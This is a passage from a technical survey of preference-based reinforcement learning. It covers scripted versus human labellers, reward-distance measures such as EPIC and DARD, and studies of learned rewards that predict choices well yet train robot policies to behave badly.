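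Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently beats earlier methods on simulated locomotion and arm tasks when a program with access to expert information provides the labels. However, PAWS gives a mistake in an otherwise good clip the same weight as the good actions around it, so the policy needs other clips to unlearn the mistake. If the advantages are uninformative, the weights become equal and PAWS copies the data, just as AWR does with zero rewards. Tests of PAWS on favourable recordings therefore need the same check with wrong rewards.

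### Spreading ten answers over thousands of clips

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOTP, a method that starts with only ten labelled pairs of clips. VOTP uses a network trained on videos of everyday human activities to turn each clip into a list of numbers. It then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones by optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two groups. Each clip has a fixed total weight to divide among its matches, so many unlabelled clips can't all match the same labelled one.

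Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to label clips C and D. Each clip has a share of 0.5. The program matches A to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.1, and B to C with 0.1 and to D with 0.4. The evidence that C is better than D is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

The maximum is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the normalised score is 0.6. With more labelled pairs, the program adds up the evidence from all of them. It discards labels with low scores and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest. A stricter threshold gives fewer but more accurate labels. Copying the label of the most similar pair worked less well than optimal transport.

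Luu and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs this way for locomotion and 50,000 for Meta-World. A scripted teacher gave the ten original answers on all but one dataset. The table shows the individual scores averaged over four datasets of each kind.

| Method | Locomotion | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| Standard reward model | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| LiRE | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| DPPO | 58.7 | 39.6 |
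| IPL | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| CPL | 26.8 | 42.4 |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6 |

VOTP came close to the true reward with ten answers. Without the extra labels, the standard reward model needed 50 to 100 answers to come close on locomotion and about 1,000 on Meta-World. Luu and colleagues conclude that methods with a reward model generally do better with few answers. That holds for locomotion, but on Meta-World all three direct methods beat the standard reward model.

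The locomotion scores come from D4RL and the Meta-World recordings from the work on CPL, not from the datasets that Choi and colleagues built. The main comparison doesn't include a wrong reward either, but Li and colleagues report results with one for the same D4RL data and algorithm. On Walker-medium-expert, IQL scored 106.2 with every reward set to zero, and VOTP scored 108.1, so that dataset barely distinguishes a good reward from none. Hopper-medium-replay is more informative, with VOTP scoring 91.1 and the standard reward model 36.5 from the same ten answers. *PrefMoE*, also from 2026, reports results on Hopper and AntMaze recordings, so the harder datasets have not replaced the older ones.

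## Scripted teachers and human labellers

Most experiments on learning from preferences replace human labellers with a scripted teacher, which picks the clip with the higher ground-truth reward. Researchers do this mainly to save time. Lee and colleagues' benchmark, *B-Pref*, allows up to 20,000 answers per training run on Meta-World. A person taking four seconds per answer would need about 22 hours to give that many, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

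A scripted teacher also lets researchers measure how well a policy does on the true reward, because they know the reward behind every answer. They can't do this with a human teacher, since nobody can write down the reward in a person's head. Lee and colleagues divide the return of the policy trained on the teacher's answers by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward. A result of 0.9 means that learning the reward from comparisons reduced the robot's return by 10%.

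### Teachers with deliberate flaws

People are less reliable than a perfect script, so B-Pref includes scripted teachers that behave imperfectly. For each pair of clips, the program goes through four steps:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a minimum, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals are closer than a set margin, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws a choice at random, and the better clip has the higher probability.
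4. It reverses a fixed share of its choices to imitate slips.

The probability in the third step is a version of the Bradley–Terry model with two extra settings:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\right)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight it gives the early steps. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks the clip with the higher total. Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher and change one setting at a time.

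| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | $\beta = 1$ | Errs on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Short memory | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Mistaken | 10% of answers reversed | Errs equally often on close and clear pairs |
| Skipping | Minimum total | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Margin for ties | Declares a tie when the totals are similar |

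With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, a step ten places before the end counts 35% as much as the last one, and the first step counts less than 1% as much. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks the worse of two clips about 27% of the time if their totals are 31 and 30, but less than 1% of the time if they are 35 and 30. The same $\beta$ therefore makes the teacher more reliable on a task with larger rewards.

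The limits for skipping and ties are a tenth of what an average clip of the current policy earns. If the policy collects 600 points in 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30, and both limits are 3. The limits rise as the policy improves, so clips must earn more to avoid a skip and differ by more to avoid a tie.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their PPO-based version of the 2017 method, on the Walker, the Quadruped and two Meta-World robot-arm tasks. Both methods started with the same kind of exploration phase and chose questions by disagreement. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially the robot-arm ones. Both methods learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, which never give a wrong answer. Both often did poorly with the inconsistent and mistaken teachers.

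On the Quadruped, teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than a perfect teacher. A perfect teacher has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the reward model then trains on that answer as if it were a clear win. This may be why declaring ties helped.

The researchers also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model to predict each recorded choice with a probability of 95% instead of 100%. It hardly helped on the Walker with 500 answers from the mistaken teacher. Smoothing allows for wrong answers but doesn't try to identify them, while later methods such as TREND do.

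The errors of the inconsistent and mistaken teachers are also easy to reduce, because they are independent of each other. If a teacher reverses 10% of its answers, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8%. Repetition doesn't help with the short-memory teacher, which makes the same error every time it sees the same pair, or with people who consistently judge by a criterion that the script leaves out.

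### Where people and scripts disagree

In the Preference Transformer study, Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those of a perfect scripted teacher and called the disagreement rate "quite high" on every task. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted label favoured the clip in which the four-legged robot was nearer the goal, although the robot had flipped onto its back. The researchers chose the other clip. The scripted labels also did not reflect whether the robot was heading in the right direction or whether the Walker was falling.

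Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. Kim and colleagues told labellers to rank an unsteady Hopper below a steady one, even if the unsteady one had travelled further, and to do the same for a Walker that was about to fall or walking on one leg. The benchmark's reward has no such rule, so a falling robot keeps collecting points for speed and for staying up until it crosses the limit that ends the episode. Human and scripted labels could therefore differ even when both correctly followed their own criteria.

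The choice of teacher can change which method looks best. The table shows average scores for policies trained with each kind of label on the same pairs of clips.

| Tasks | Labels | Standard network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
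| Hopper and Walker | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On locomotion, the Preference Transformer beat the standard network by 21 points with human labels but had no advantage with scripted ones. The standard network's drop with human labels came entirely from the Hopper, where its scores varied greatly between runs. On the Walker, it did about as well with either kind of label.

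Scores on some single tasks also changed much more than the averages. The Preference Transformer's overall score in AntMaze was almost the same with both teachers, but on one dataset from the large maze it rose from 23.1 with scripted labels to 42.4 with human ones. On another dataset from the same maze, it fell from 44.5 to 19.6.

### Labels from crowd workers

The labellers in that study were experts who knew what the robots were supposed to do. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45 with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They collected 2,000 comparisons for most tasks, and each locomotion clip lasted four seconds.

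Each worker received a description of the task, rules for judging it, and five examples that the researchers had answered and explained. The researchers also answered a small set of questions and used their answers to discard labels that fell below a required accuracy. When they noticed common misunderstandings, they rewrote the task description.

To test these measures, experts labelled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Five workers then labelled 100 clips each under three conditions. The first used only the description, the second added the examples, and the third added the filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each stage and reached 98%.

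That figure measures rule-following more than judgement. Under the instructions for the left turn, workers had to prefer a car that finished over one that didn't, and a car that stayed on the road without a collision over one that left the road or crashed. If neither rule decided it, the faster car won, though workers could call a tie if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program could apply most of these rules. The Walker required more judgement because workers had to recognise an "abnormal" way of walking. A filter based on expert answers can also remove careful workers whose preferences differ from the experts'.

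Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on nine sets of Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah recordings. They used IQL and two other offline algorithms. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, and TD3+BC penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions. The table shows scores averaged over three runs.

| Algorithm | Reward network | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
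|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Standard | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Standard | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3+BC | Standard | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3+BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

How closely crowd labels match scripted ones depends on the algorithm. With IQL, the two did almost equally well, and both scored about eight points below the task reward with the standard reward network. With TD3+BC, crowd labels scored 23 points lower than scripted ones with the standard network and eight points higher with the transformer.

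Crowd labels had their clearest advantage in driving. Across three tasks, policies trained with IQL on crowd labels reached the goal 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels. Policies trained on a hand-written reward with eight terms, which the researchers had revised several times, reached it 70% of the time. Most of the lead for crowd labels came from the left turn, where the policy trained on them succeeded 70% of the time and the other two succeeded just over half the time. In one example, the policy trained on the hand-written reward drove into a slow car at the junction, while the one trained on crowd labels waited behind it.

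### Does near-equality show that the labels are equally good?

Two policies can score the same because both sets of labels taught the right reward, or because the policies could learn the task from the recordings with almost no help from a reward. Luu and colleagues provide a check by training IQL with every reward set to zero on four of the datasets that Yuan and colleagues used. In the table, the zero-reward scores come from Luu and colleagues, and the others come from the standard network in *Uni-RLHF*.

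| Dataset | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 28.0 | 70.1 | 87.1 | 97.4 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 107.7 | 94.3 | 107.4 |
| Walker-medium-replay | 19.4 | 68.6 | 67.3 | 82.2 |
| Walker-medium-expert | 100.7 | 109.8 | 109.4 | 111.7 |

The two teams may have tuned IQL differently, so only large gaps between their scores are meaningful. On the first three datasets, both kinds of labels raised the policy's score far above the zero-reward score, so both contained useful information about the task. On Walker-medium-expert and Hopper-medium, the match between scores from the two kinds of labels means very little. Li and colleagues reached 53.1 on Hopper-medium with zero rewards, while Yuan and colleagues scored 51.8 with scripted labels and 50.8 with crowd labels, so neither set of labels seems to have helped there.

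The overall averages also match partly because differences cancel out. Crowd labels were 17 points ahead on Hopper-medium-replay and 13 points behind on Hopper-medium-expert.

Studies conflict on whether scripted or human labels give better results on Hopper-medium-replay. With the standard network, Kim and colleagues scored 62.8 from scripted labels and 11.6 from their own human labels, while Yuan and colleagues scored 70.1 from scripted labels and 87.1 from crowdsourced ones. The transformer scored 84.5 with Kim and colleagues' human labels and 22.7 with Yuan and colleagues'. Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels, even in large numbers, didn't work on this dataset for any of the methods they compared, and used Kim and colleagues' human labels instead. The teams used different numbers of labels and their reward networks differed in detail, so these results don't show which kind of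 label is better.

Luu and colleagues also compared scripted and human answers using VOTP, which spreads ten answers over thousands of clips. Across seven datasets, switching to human answers lowered the average score only from 78.6 to 75.5. Nearly four-fifths of that drop came from Walker-medium-expert, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. IQL reached 100.7 on that dataset with no reward information, so the human answers may have done harm. With only ten answers, VOTP can copy one unusual judgement onto many pairs. But scores on this dataset vary by several points between runs, so the ten-point gap between VOTP and IQL isn't conclusive.

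Scripted labels have an advantage in all of these locomotion tests because the final score uses the same reward as the script. If labellers prefer a steady gait to a fast one and the robot learns the steady gait, its score goes down. The driving tests are fairer in this respect because they count how often the car reaches its goal. Kim and colleagues also compared AntMaze policies by watching pairs of unlabelled videos, and they preferred the behaviour trained with the Preference Transformer. That test measures labellers' preferences more directly, but the judges had designed the method themselves.

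### When labellers want different things

A single reward model cannot represent disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer a fast robot and 40% always prefer a steady one. The Bradley–Terry model fits their pooled answers best when it scores the fast clip $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the steady one. It would learn the same gap if every labeller chose the fast clip 60% of the time. A policy trained to maximise this reward always runs fast, so it never moves the way the minority prefers.

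Learning a separate reward for each user requires each of them to answer many questions. Some methods share information between users while still treating each one individually. Identity embedding learns a short list of numbers for each user and feeds it to the reward model along with the robot's state. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers such a list from the user's answers, assuming that all users' preferences come from one common range.

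Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead sort users into a few groups and train one policy per group. Their approach is intended for products such as powered exoskeletons, which must pass safety checks before sale. A manufacturer can test three policies much more easily than one for every customer.

In the PREC method, people mark single clips as good or bad. PREC first trains a network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. The reward models take this network's output as input, so they don't need to use the few available labels to learn how the robot moves. PREC then alternates between assigning each user to a group and refitting the groups' rewards.

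To assign a user to a group, the program calculates how well each group's reward explains the user's labels. Suppose a user marks three clips as good, bad and good. The first group's reward gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the second group's gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.39 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the user has a 0.83 probability of belonging to the first, so the program assigns them to it.

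When a group has only two or three members, refitting can fit its reward to their accidental answers. PREC therefore also trains each group's reward on everyone else's labels, with a small weight. Once the groups stop changing, IQL trains a policy on each group's reward.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users on the Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Ant. Each user had different weights on three qualities, such as energy use, posture and regularity of gait, and labelled 50 or 100 clips. The researchers measured how well the final policies suited the users on average and the worst-off 30%. With three or five groups, PREC did better on both measures than a pooled reward, separate rewards, identity embedding and VPL. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels with the kinds of errors used in B-Pref.

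The researchers attribute the weakness of the individual methods to the small number of labels per person, and note that these methods may do better with more. PREC also serves some users badly. On the Ant, average user satisfaction was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and satisfaction among the worst-off 30% was 0.17, with both figures averaged over versions with two, three and five groups. All of these users were programs with stable preferences along three known dimensions. Real people may not fall into a few groups, and they may change their minds.

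Another option is to have labellers judge separate qualities and let each user decide later how much of each they want. Yuan and colleagues had crowd workers compare clips of the Walker on speed, stride, torso height, preferred leg and how human the movement looked. They trained a single policy that takes a target level for each quality as input and could change the Walker's speed and height while it was walking. To check human likeness, the most subjective quality, they showed five people videos made with three target levels of it. All five identified the most human one, and four identified the least human. This approach handles disagreement about how much of a quality is desirable, but it still requires people to agree on what "human" looks like.

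### Turning live ratings into comparisons

Comparisons interrupt the labeller's view of what the robot is doing. Labellers can instead rate the robot continuously while it practises, but their standards shift. Someone might give clumsy steps a 0.8 in the first minute because the robot has finally moved, and give better steps a 0.5 ten minutes later because they now expect more. A reward model trained to reproduce these numbers would score the clumsy steps higher.

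*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) converts such ratings into comparisons. It compares only moments close together in time, because the person's standard has had little chance to change between them, and filters out ambiguous ratings. In a second version, reward models trained on different people's ratings vote on which behaviour is better. Both versions beat methods that learn directly from the numerical ratings, and the voting version even beat expert-designed rewards. Kim and colleagues point out that methods that combine several people's feedback in this way usually still produce one policy for everyone. Voting can remove one person's mistakes, but it also overrides a minority with a consistent preference.

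### AI models as labellers

Vision-language models, which process images and text, can replace the labeller. One approach scores images against a written description of the task, and ROVED uses it for its cheap labels. Luu and colleagues describe such scores as often noisy and inconsistent.

The other approach is to ask the model a question in words. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues give a model two images and a written goal, ask it to describe the images, and then ask which is closer to the goal. The program discards a pair if the model's answer is that there is no difference. The model gave more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy rose as the images became less alike. This suits a task such as folding a cloth, where one image shows progress, but a still image of a Hopper doesn't show how fast it is moving or whether it is about to recover its balance.

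Luu and colleagues add that this approach depends on carefully written prompts. A prompt plays the same role as the instructions given to crowd workers, so a model that follows it well may reproduce the prompt writer's priorities instead of those of the people who will use the robot.

*RL-VLM-F* takes its correct answers from the benchmark's own reward, so its accuracy figures measure only agreement with a scripted teacher. A model could match such a teacher perfectly and still rank highly behaviour that a person would reject, such as the robot lying on its back near the goal.

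## Rewards that predict choices well and train bad behaviour

A reward model can predict a labeller's choice between almost every pair of clips and still train a robot to do something useless. Researchers call this reward misidentification. Testing the model on new choices doesn't reveal the problem, because a misidentified reward predicts those well too.

### How to judge a learned reward

To measure how well the reward model predicts choices, the program holds back some of the labeller's answers during training. It then counts how often the model gives the higher total reward to the clip the labeller chose. The held-back clips usually come from the same source as the training clips, so the result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on other behaviour.

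The usual, more demanding test is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward may fail this test because the learning algorithm couldn't maximise it, and a bad reward may pass by luck. Suppose a robot can reach three places, and the user likes A best, then B, then C. A robot trained on a reward that ranks them A, C, B still goes to A, so the reward passes the test. If something later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, which the user likes least.

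Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. The difficulty is that two rewards can look very different and have the same best policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive number has no effect on which policies are best. Neither does shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and changes the reward to

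$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over $T$ steps the additions cancel, apart from $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term fades to zero over a long episode, and the second depends only on where the robot started.

Their distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping first. It replaces each reward with

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

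where $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all states. For example, take a robot with two positions, far from a goal and near it, whose true reward is always zero. A designer adds shaping with $\Phi = 0$ far away, $\Phi = 10$ nearby and $\gamma = 0.9$, so moving from far to near earns 9. If both positions are equally common, a step from the near position earns −5.5 on average, a step from the far one earns 4.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The formula gives

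$$9 + 0.9 \times (-5.5) - 4.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

which is the true reward again.

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a collection of steps, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The scale of either reward doesn't affect the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

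The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which steps are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward they built to fool their EPIC method, in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on random movements and below 0.001 on an expert's movements, because neither often went near the spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage earned a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

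### Later distances

EPIC pairs states at random, so it needs scores for impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A network trained on real movement scores such moves arbitrarily. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the robot's physics.

They tested both distances on Reacher, where the tip of a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another on exact reward values. The policy trained on the first earned 32.8, and the policy trained on the second earned 82.3. By EPIC, the comparison-trained reward was slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. By DARD, it was correctly further away, at 0.064 against 0.050, although the gap is small for such a large difference in behaviour.

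DARD assumes that the physics will stay the same. It also works poorly when neighbouring steps have similar rewards, as they do in the many continuous-control tasks where a robot moves in small time steps and its reward is the distance to a goal.

*STARC* (2023) sets out a general framework for such distances and shows that EPIC converts each reward to a standard form, divides it by its overall size, and measures the difference that remains. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC's standard form exactly requires the reward for every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Larger problems need estimates from samples.

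These distances are most useful on benchmarks, where researchers know the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the larger clusters of similar rewards. But reward models trained on similar clips may end up in the same cluster because they share a mistake.

### High accuracy and failed tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of the problem. Besides Reacher, it uses two simulated care tasks. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

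To get a wide range of behaviour, Tien and colleagues took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A scripted teacher compared every pair of 324 resulting trajectories, giving 52,326 answers with no mistakes. They tested the reward model's predictions on another 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

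| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learning algorithm might simply have failed to maximise a good reward. To check, the researchers scored both sets of policies under the learned reward. If policy training were at fault, the successful policies should score higher. They scored lower on all three tasks:

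| Task | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the successful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The algorithm had therefore done its job, and the reward was wrong.

The same check gave the opposite result on the Half-Cheetah. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward was 191 for the poor policy trained on it and 816 for the successful policy, so the failure came from policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity. The Half-Cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

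Collecting more comparisons didn't reliably help. On Feeding, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. On Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

On Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torques, but in the training data, states with a fast-moving arm happened to have slightly higher rewards, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. If that weight were 0.1, a typical speed of 5 would add only 0.5 to the reward, too little to change many predictions. A spinning arm might reach a speed of 100, which would add 10 at every step. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one on target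 in the test clips, but its training data included few examples of such fast spinning.

On Feeding, the network learned a reward that was roughly correct in front of the mouth but wrong behind it. If $x$ is the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, then the true reward is $-|x|$, which falls with distance from the mouth. In front of the mouth, $-|x|$ equals $x$, and nearly all the training trajectories stayed there. The network learned something close to $x$, which keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

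The Itch Scratching policy made a similar mistake about direction. It also turned the last section of the arm in circles because the reward model had put weight on two of its joint commands.

Tien and colleagues found these errors with saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. On Feeding, a correct map would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth, but the learned reward's map stayed nearly constant. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) had used such maps on networks trained on exact reward values in simple grid worlds and Atari games. In one grid world, the map suggested that a network had learned the wrong rule. The network's outputs matched the true reward on the training data but not in a changed version of the environment. Even a network trained on exact reward values can therefore learn the wrong rule if the data is too narrow.

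### Irrelevant inputs, larger networks and noisy answers

Tien and colleagues then varied one part of the set-up at a time, starting with distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. For Reacher, these include the joint angles and speeds. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added them back. Removing distractors made no such difference on Feeding, because the input that caused the error was the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

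Larger reward networks gave steadily better policies only on Feeding with the full dataset. With few comparisons, they tended to do worse. Reward models trained on answers from an inconsistent teacher, or from one that skipped poor pairs, predicted test choices at least as well as a model trained on perfect answers, but led to far worse policies. Only 2.9% of the inconsistent teacher's answers were wrong in the large dataset.

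EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, helps explain why test accuracy did not reveal the bad behaviour these rewards would train. Tien and colleagues used it to compare each learned reward with the true one, both on the behaviour used to train the reward and on the behaviour that occurred during policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-training data | Distance during policy training |
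|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Inconsistent answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the inconsistent answers each produced a learned reward that was closer to the true reward on the training data, but further from it once a policy started maximising the learned reward. In both cases, a designer who chose the reward model that best fit the comparisons would pick the worse one.

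Leaving out a relevant input can be worse than including irrelevant ones. When the reward model for the Feeding task had no information about the food, the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97% of the time in this experiment, well above the 60% in the main comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

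Sometimes the reward model has all the information it needs but can't combine it. A robot's scratch succeeds only if it touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact, and uses limited force. The reward model didn't learn this combination even with more comparisons or a larger network. Adding a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly sharply improved the policy.

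### Why maximising a reward exposes its errors

A reward model's mistakes have little effect on its accuracy if they concern rare behaviour. Suppose it is exact on 9,999 of 10,000 training steps and gives 100 points too many on the one step in which an arm spins. Its average error is 0.01 points per step, but a policy that learns to spin the arm all the time collects the extra 100 points at every step. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even if the score is an overestimate and the behaviour was almost absent from the data. This difference between the behaviour used to fit the reward and the behaviour it later scores is called distribution shift.

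Tien and colleagues estimated the shift by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. On Feeding, their measure was 4.7 when the reward model had all the relevant information and 45.7 when it had none about the food. On Itch Scratching, it fell from 15.6 to 8.6 when they added the input for correct scratches. The measure doesn't always follow performance, though, since on Feeding it rose slightly when they removed the distractors.

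*GIFT* (2026) distinguishes two ways distribution shift causes harm. Misspecification means the reward model has learned a substitute goal, such as the signed distance to the mouth, that matched the real one in training. Misgeneralisation means its outputs are unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, whatever rule it has learned. More labels of familiar behaviour won't fix either problem.

Theory gives a similar warning. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on regret, here meaning the true return lost by using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

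$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $D$ is the EPIC distance and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward. The number $K$ measures coverage. Neither policy may make any move more than $K$ times as often as that move occurs in the data used to calculate $D$.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the distance is 0.01, no policy can lose more than 200 points. With $K = 1$, the formula limits the loss to 16. With $K = 100$, the limit is 1,600, which guarantees nothing. If the learned reward's best policy makes a move that isn't in the data, no value of $K$ is large enough. A small distance on the training data therefore limits the loss only for policies that behave much like that data. High accuracy on comparisons is even weaker evidence, because it depends only on which clip has the higher total.

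### Training a fresh policy on a finished reward

In methods such as PEBBLE, the policy and the reward model learn together, and researchers report that policy's performance. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, asked whether the finished reward model could also train a new policy. They froze the reward model, used it to train a policy from a random start, and compared the two policies' true returns.

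A Half-Cheetah experiment varied how long the original policy trained, from one million to eight million steps, and kept the number of scripted comparisons the same. Ten rewards were learned for each training length, and each reward was used to train five new policies. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons are the cause. A policy that improves quickly supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model gets few examples of how to progress from flailing to running. The original policy had already made that transition under earlier versions of the reward, but a new policy has to make it under the final version. Longer training didn't have the same effect in small grid-like tasks, so the explanation needs more testing.

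Gleave and colleagues found a similar failure in their maze with a reward learned from demonstrations. The policy trained alongside it earned −5.4, close to the −5.2 from the true reward, but a new policy trained on the finished reward earned −27.3. Retraining doesn't always fail, though. New policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned −5.6, and −5.0 after the researchers moved the wall.

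McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy is really learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a temporary aid. Such a method may be enough for someone who needs one robot to work in one setting, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot body.

Averaging several reward networks helped in one small task, where the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the other room, and a single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places there by accident. With one network, new policies did much worse than the original almost as often as they did much better. With five, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the accidental peaks differed between networks and partly cancelled out. If all the networks learn the same wrong rule, such as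 the signed distance to the mouth, averaging won't remove it.

### Fresh labels and wider data

Labelling new behaviour as it appears can help, but it doesn't always fix the problem. Christiano and colleagues' loop did badly when all its labels came at the start. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they collected ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the old trajectories and with each other, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted test choices very well, and the policy still did poorly. The reward model began with a large set of older comparisons, which may have made it slow to change.

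Choosing data more carefully may help more than collecting more of it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks with misleading patterns. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings of good walks, the agent stops only at the goal, so still water predicts success, but rewarding still water would teach the agent to stand still anywhere.

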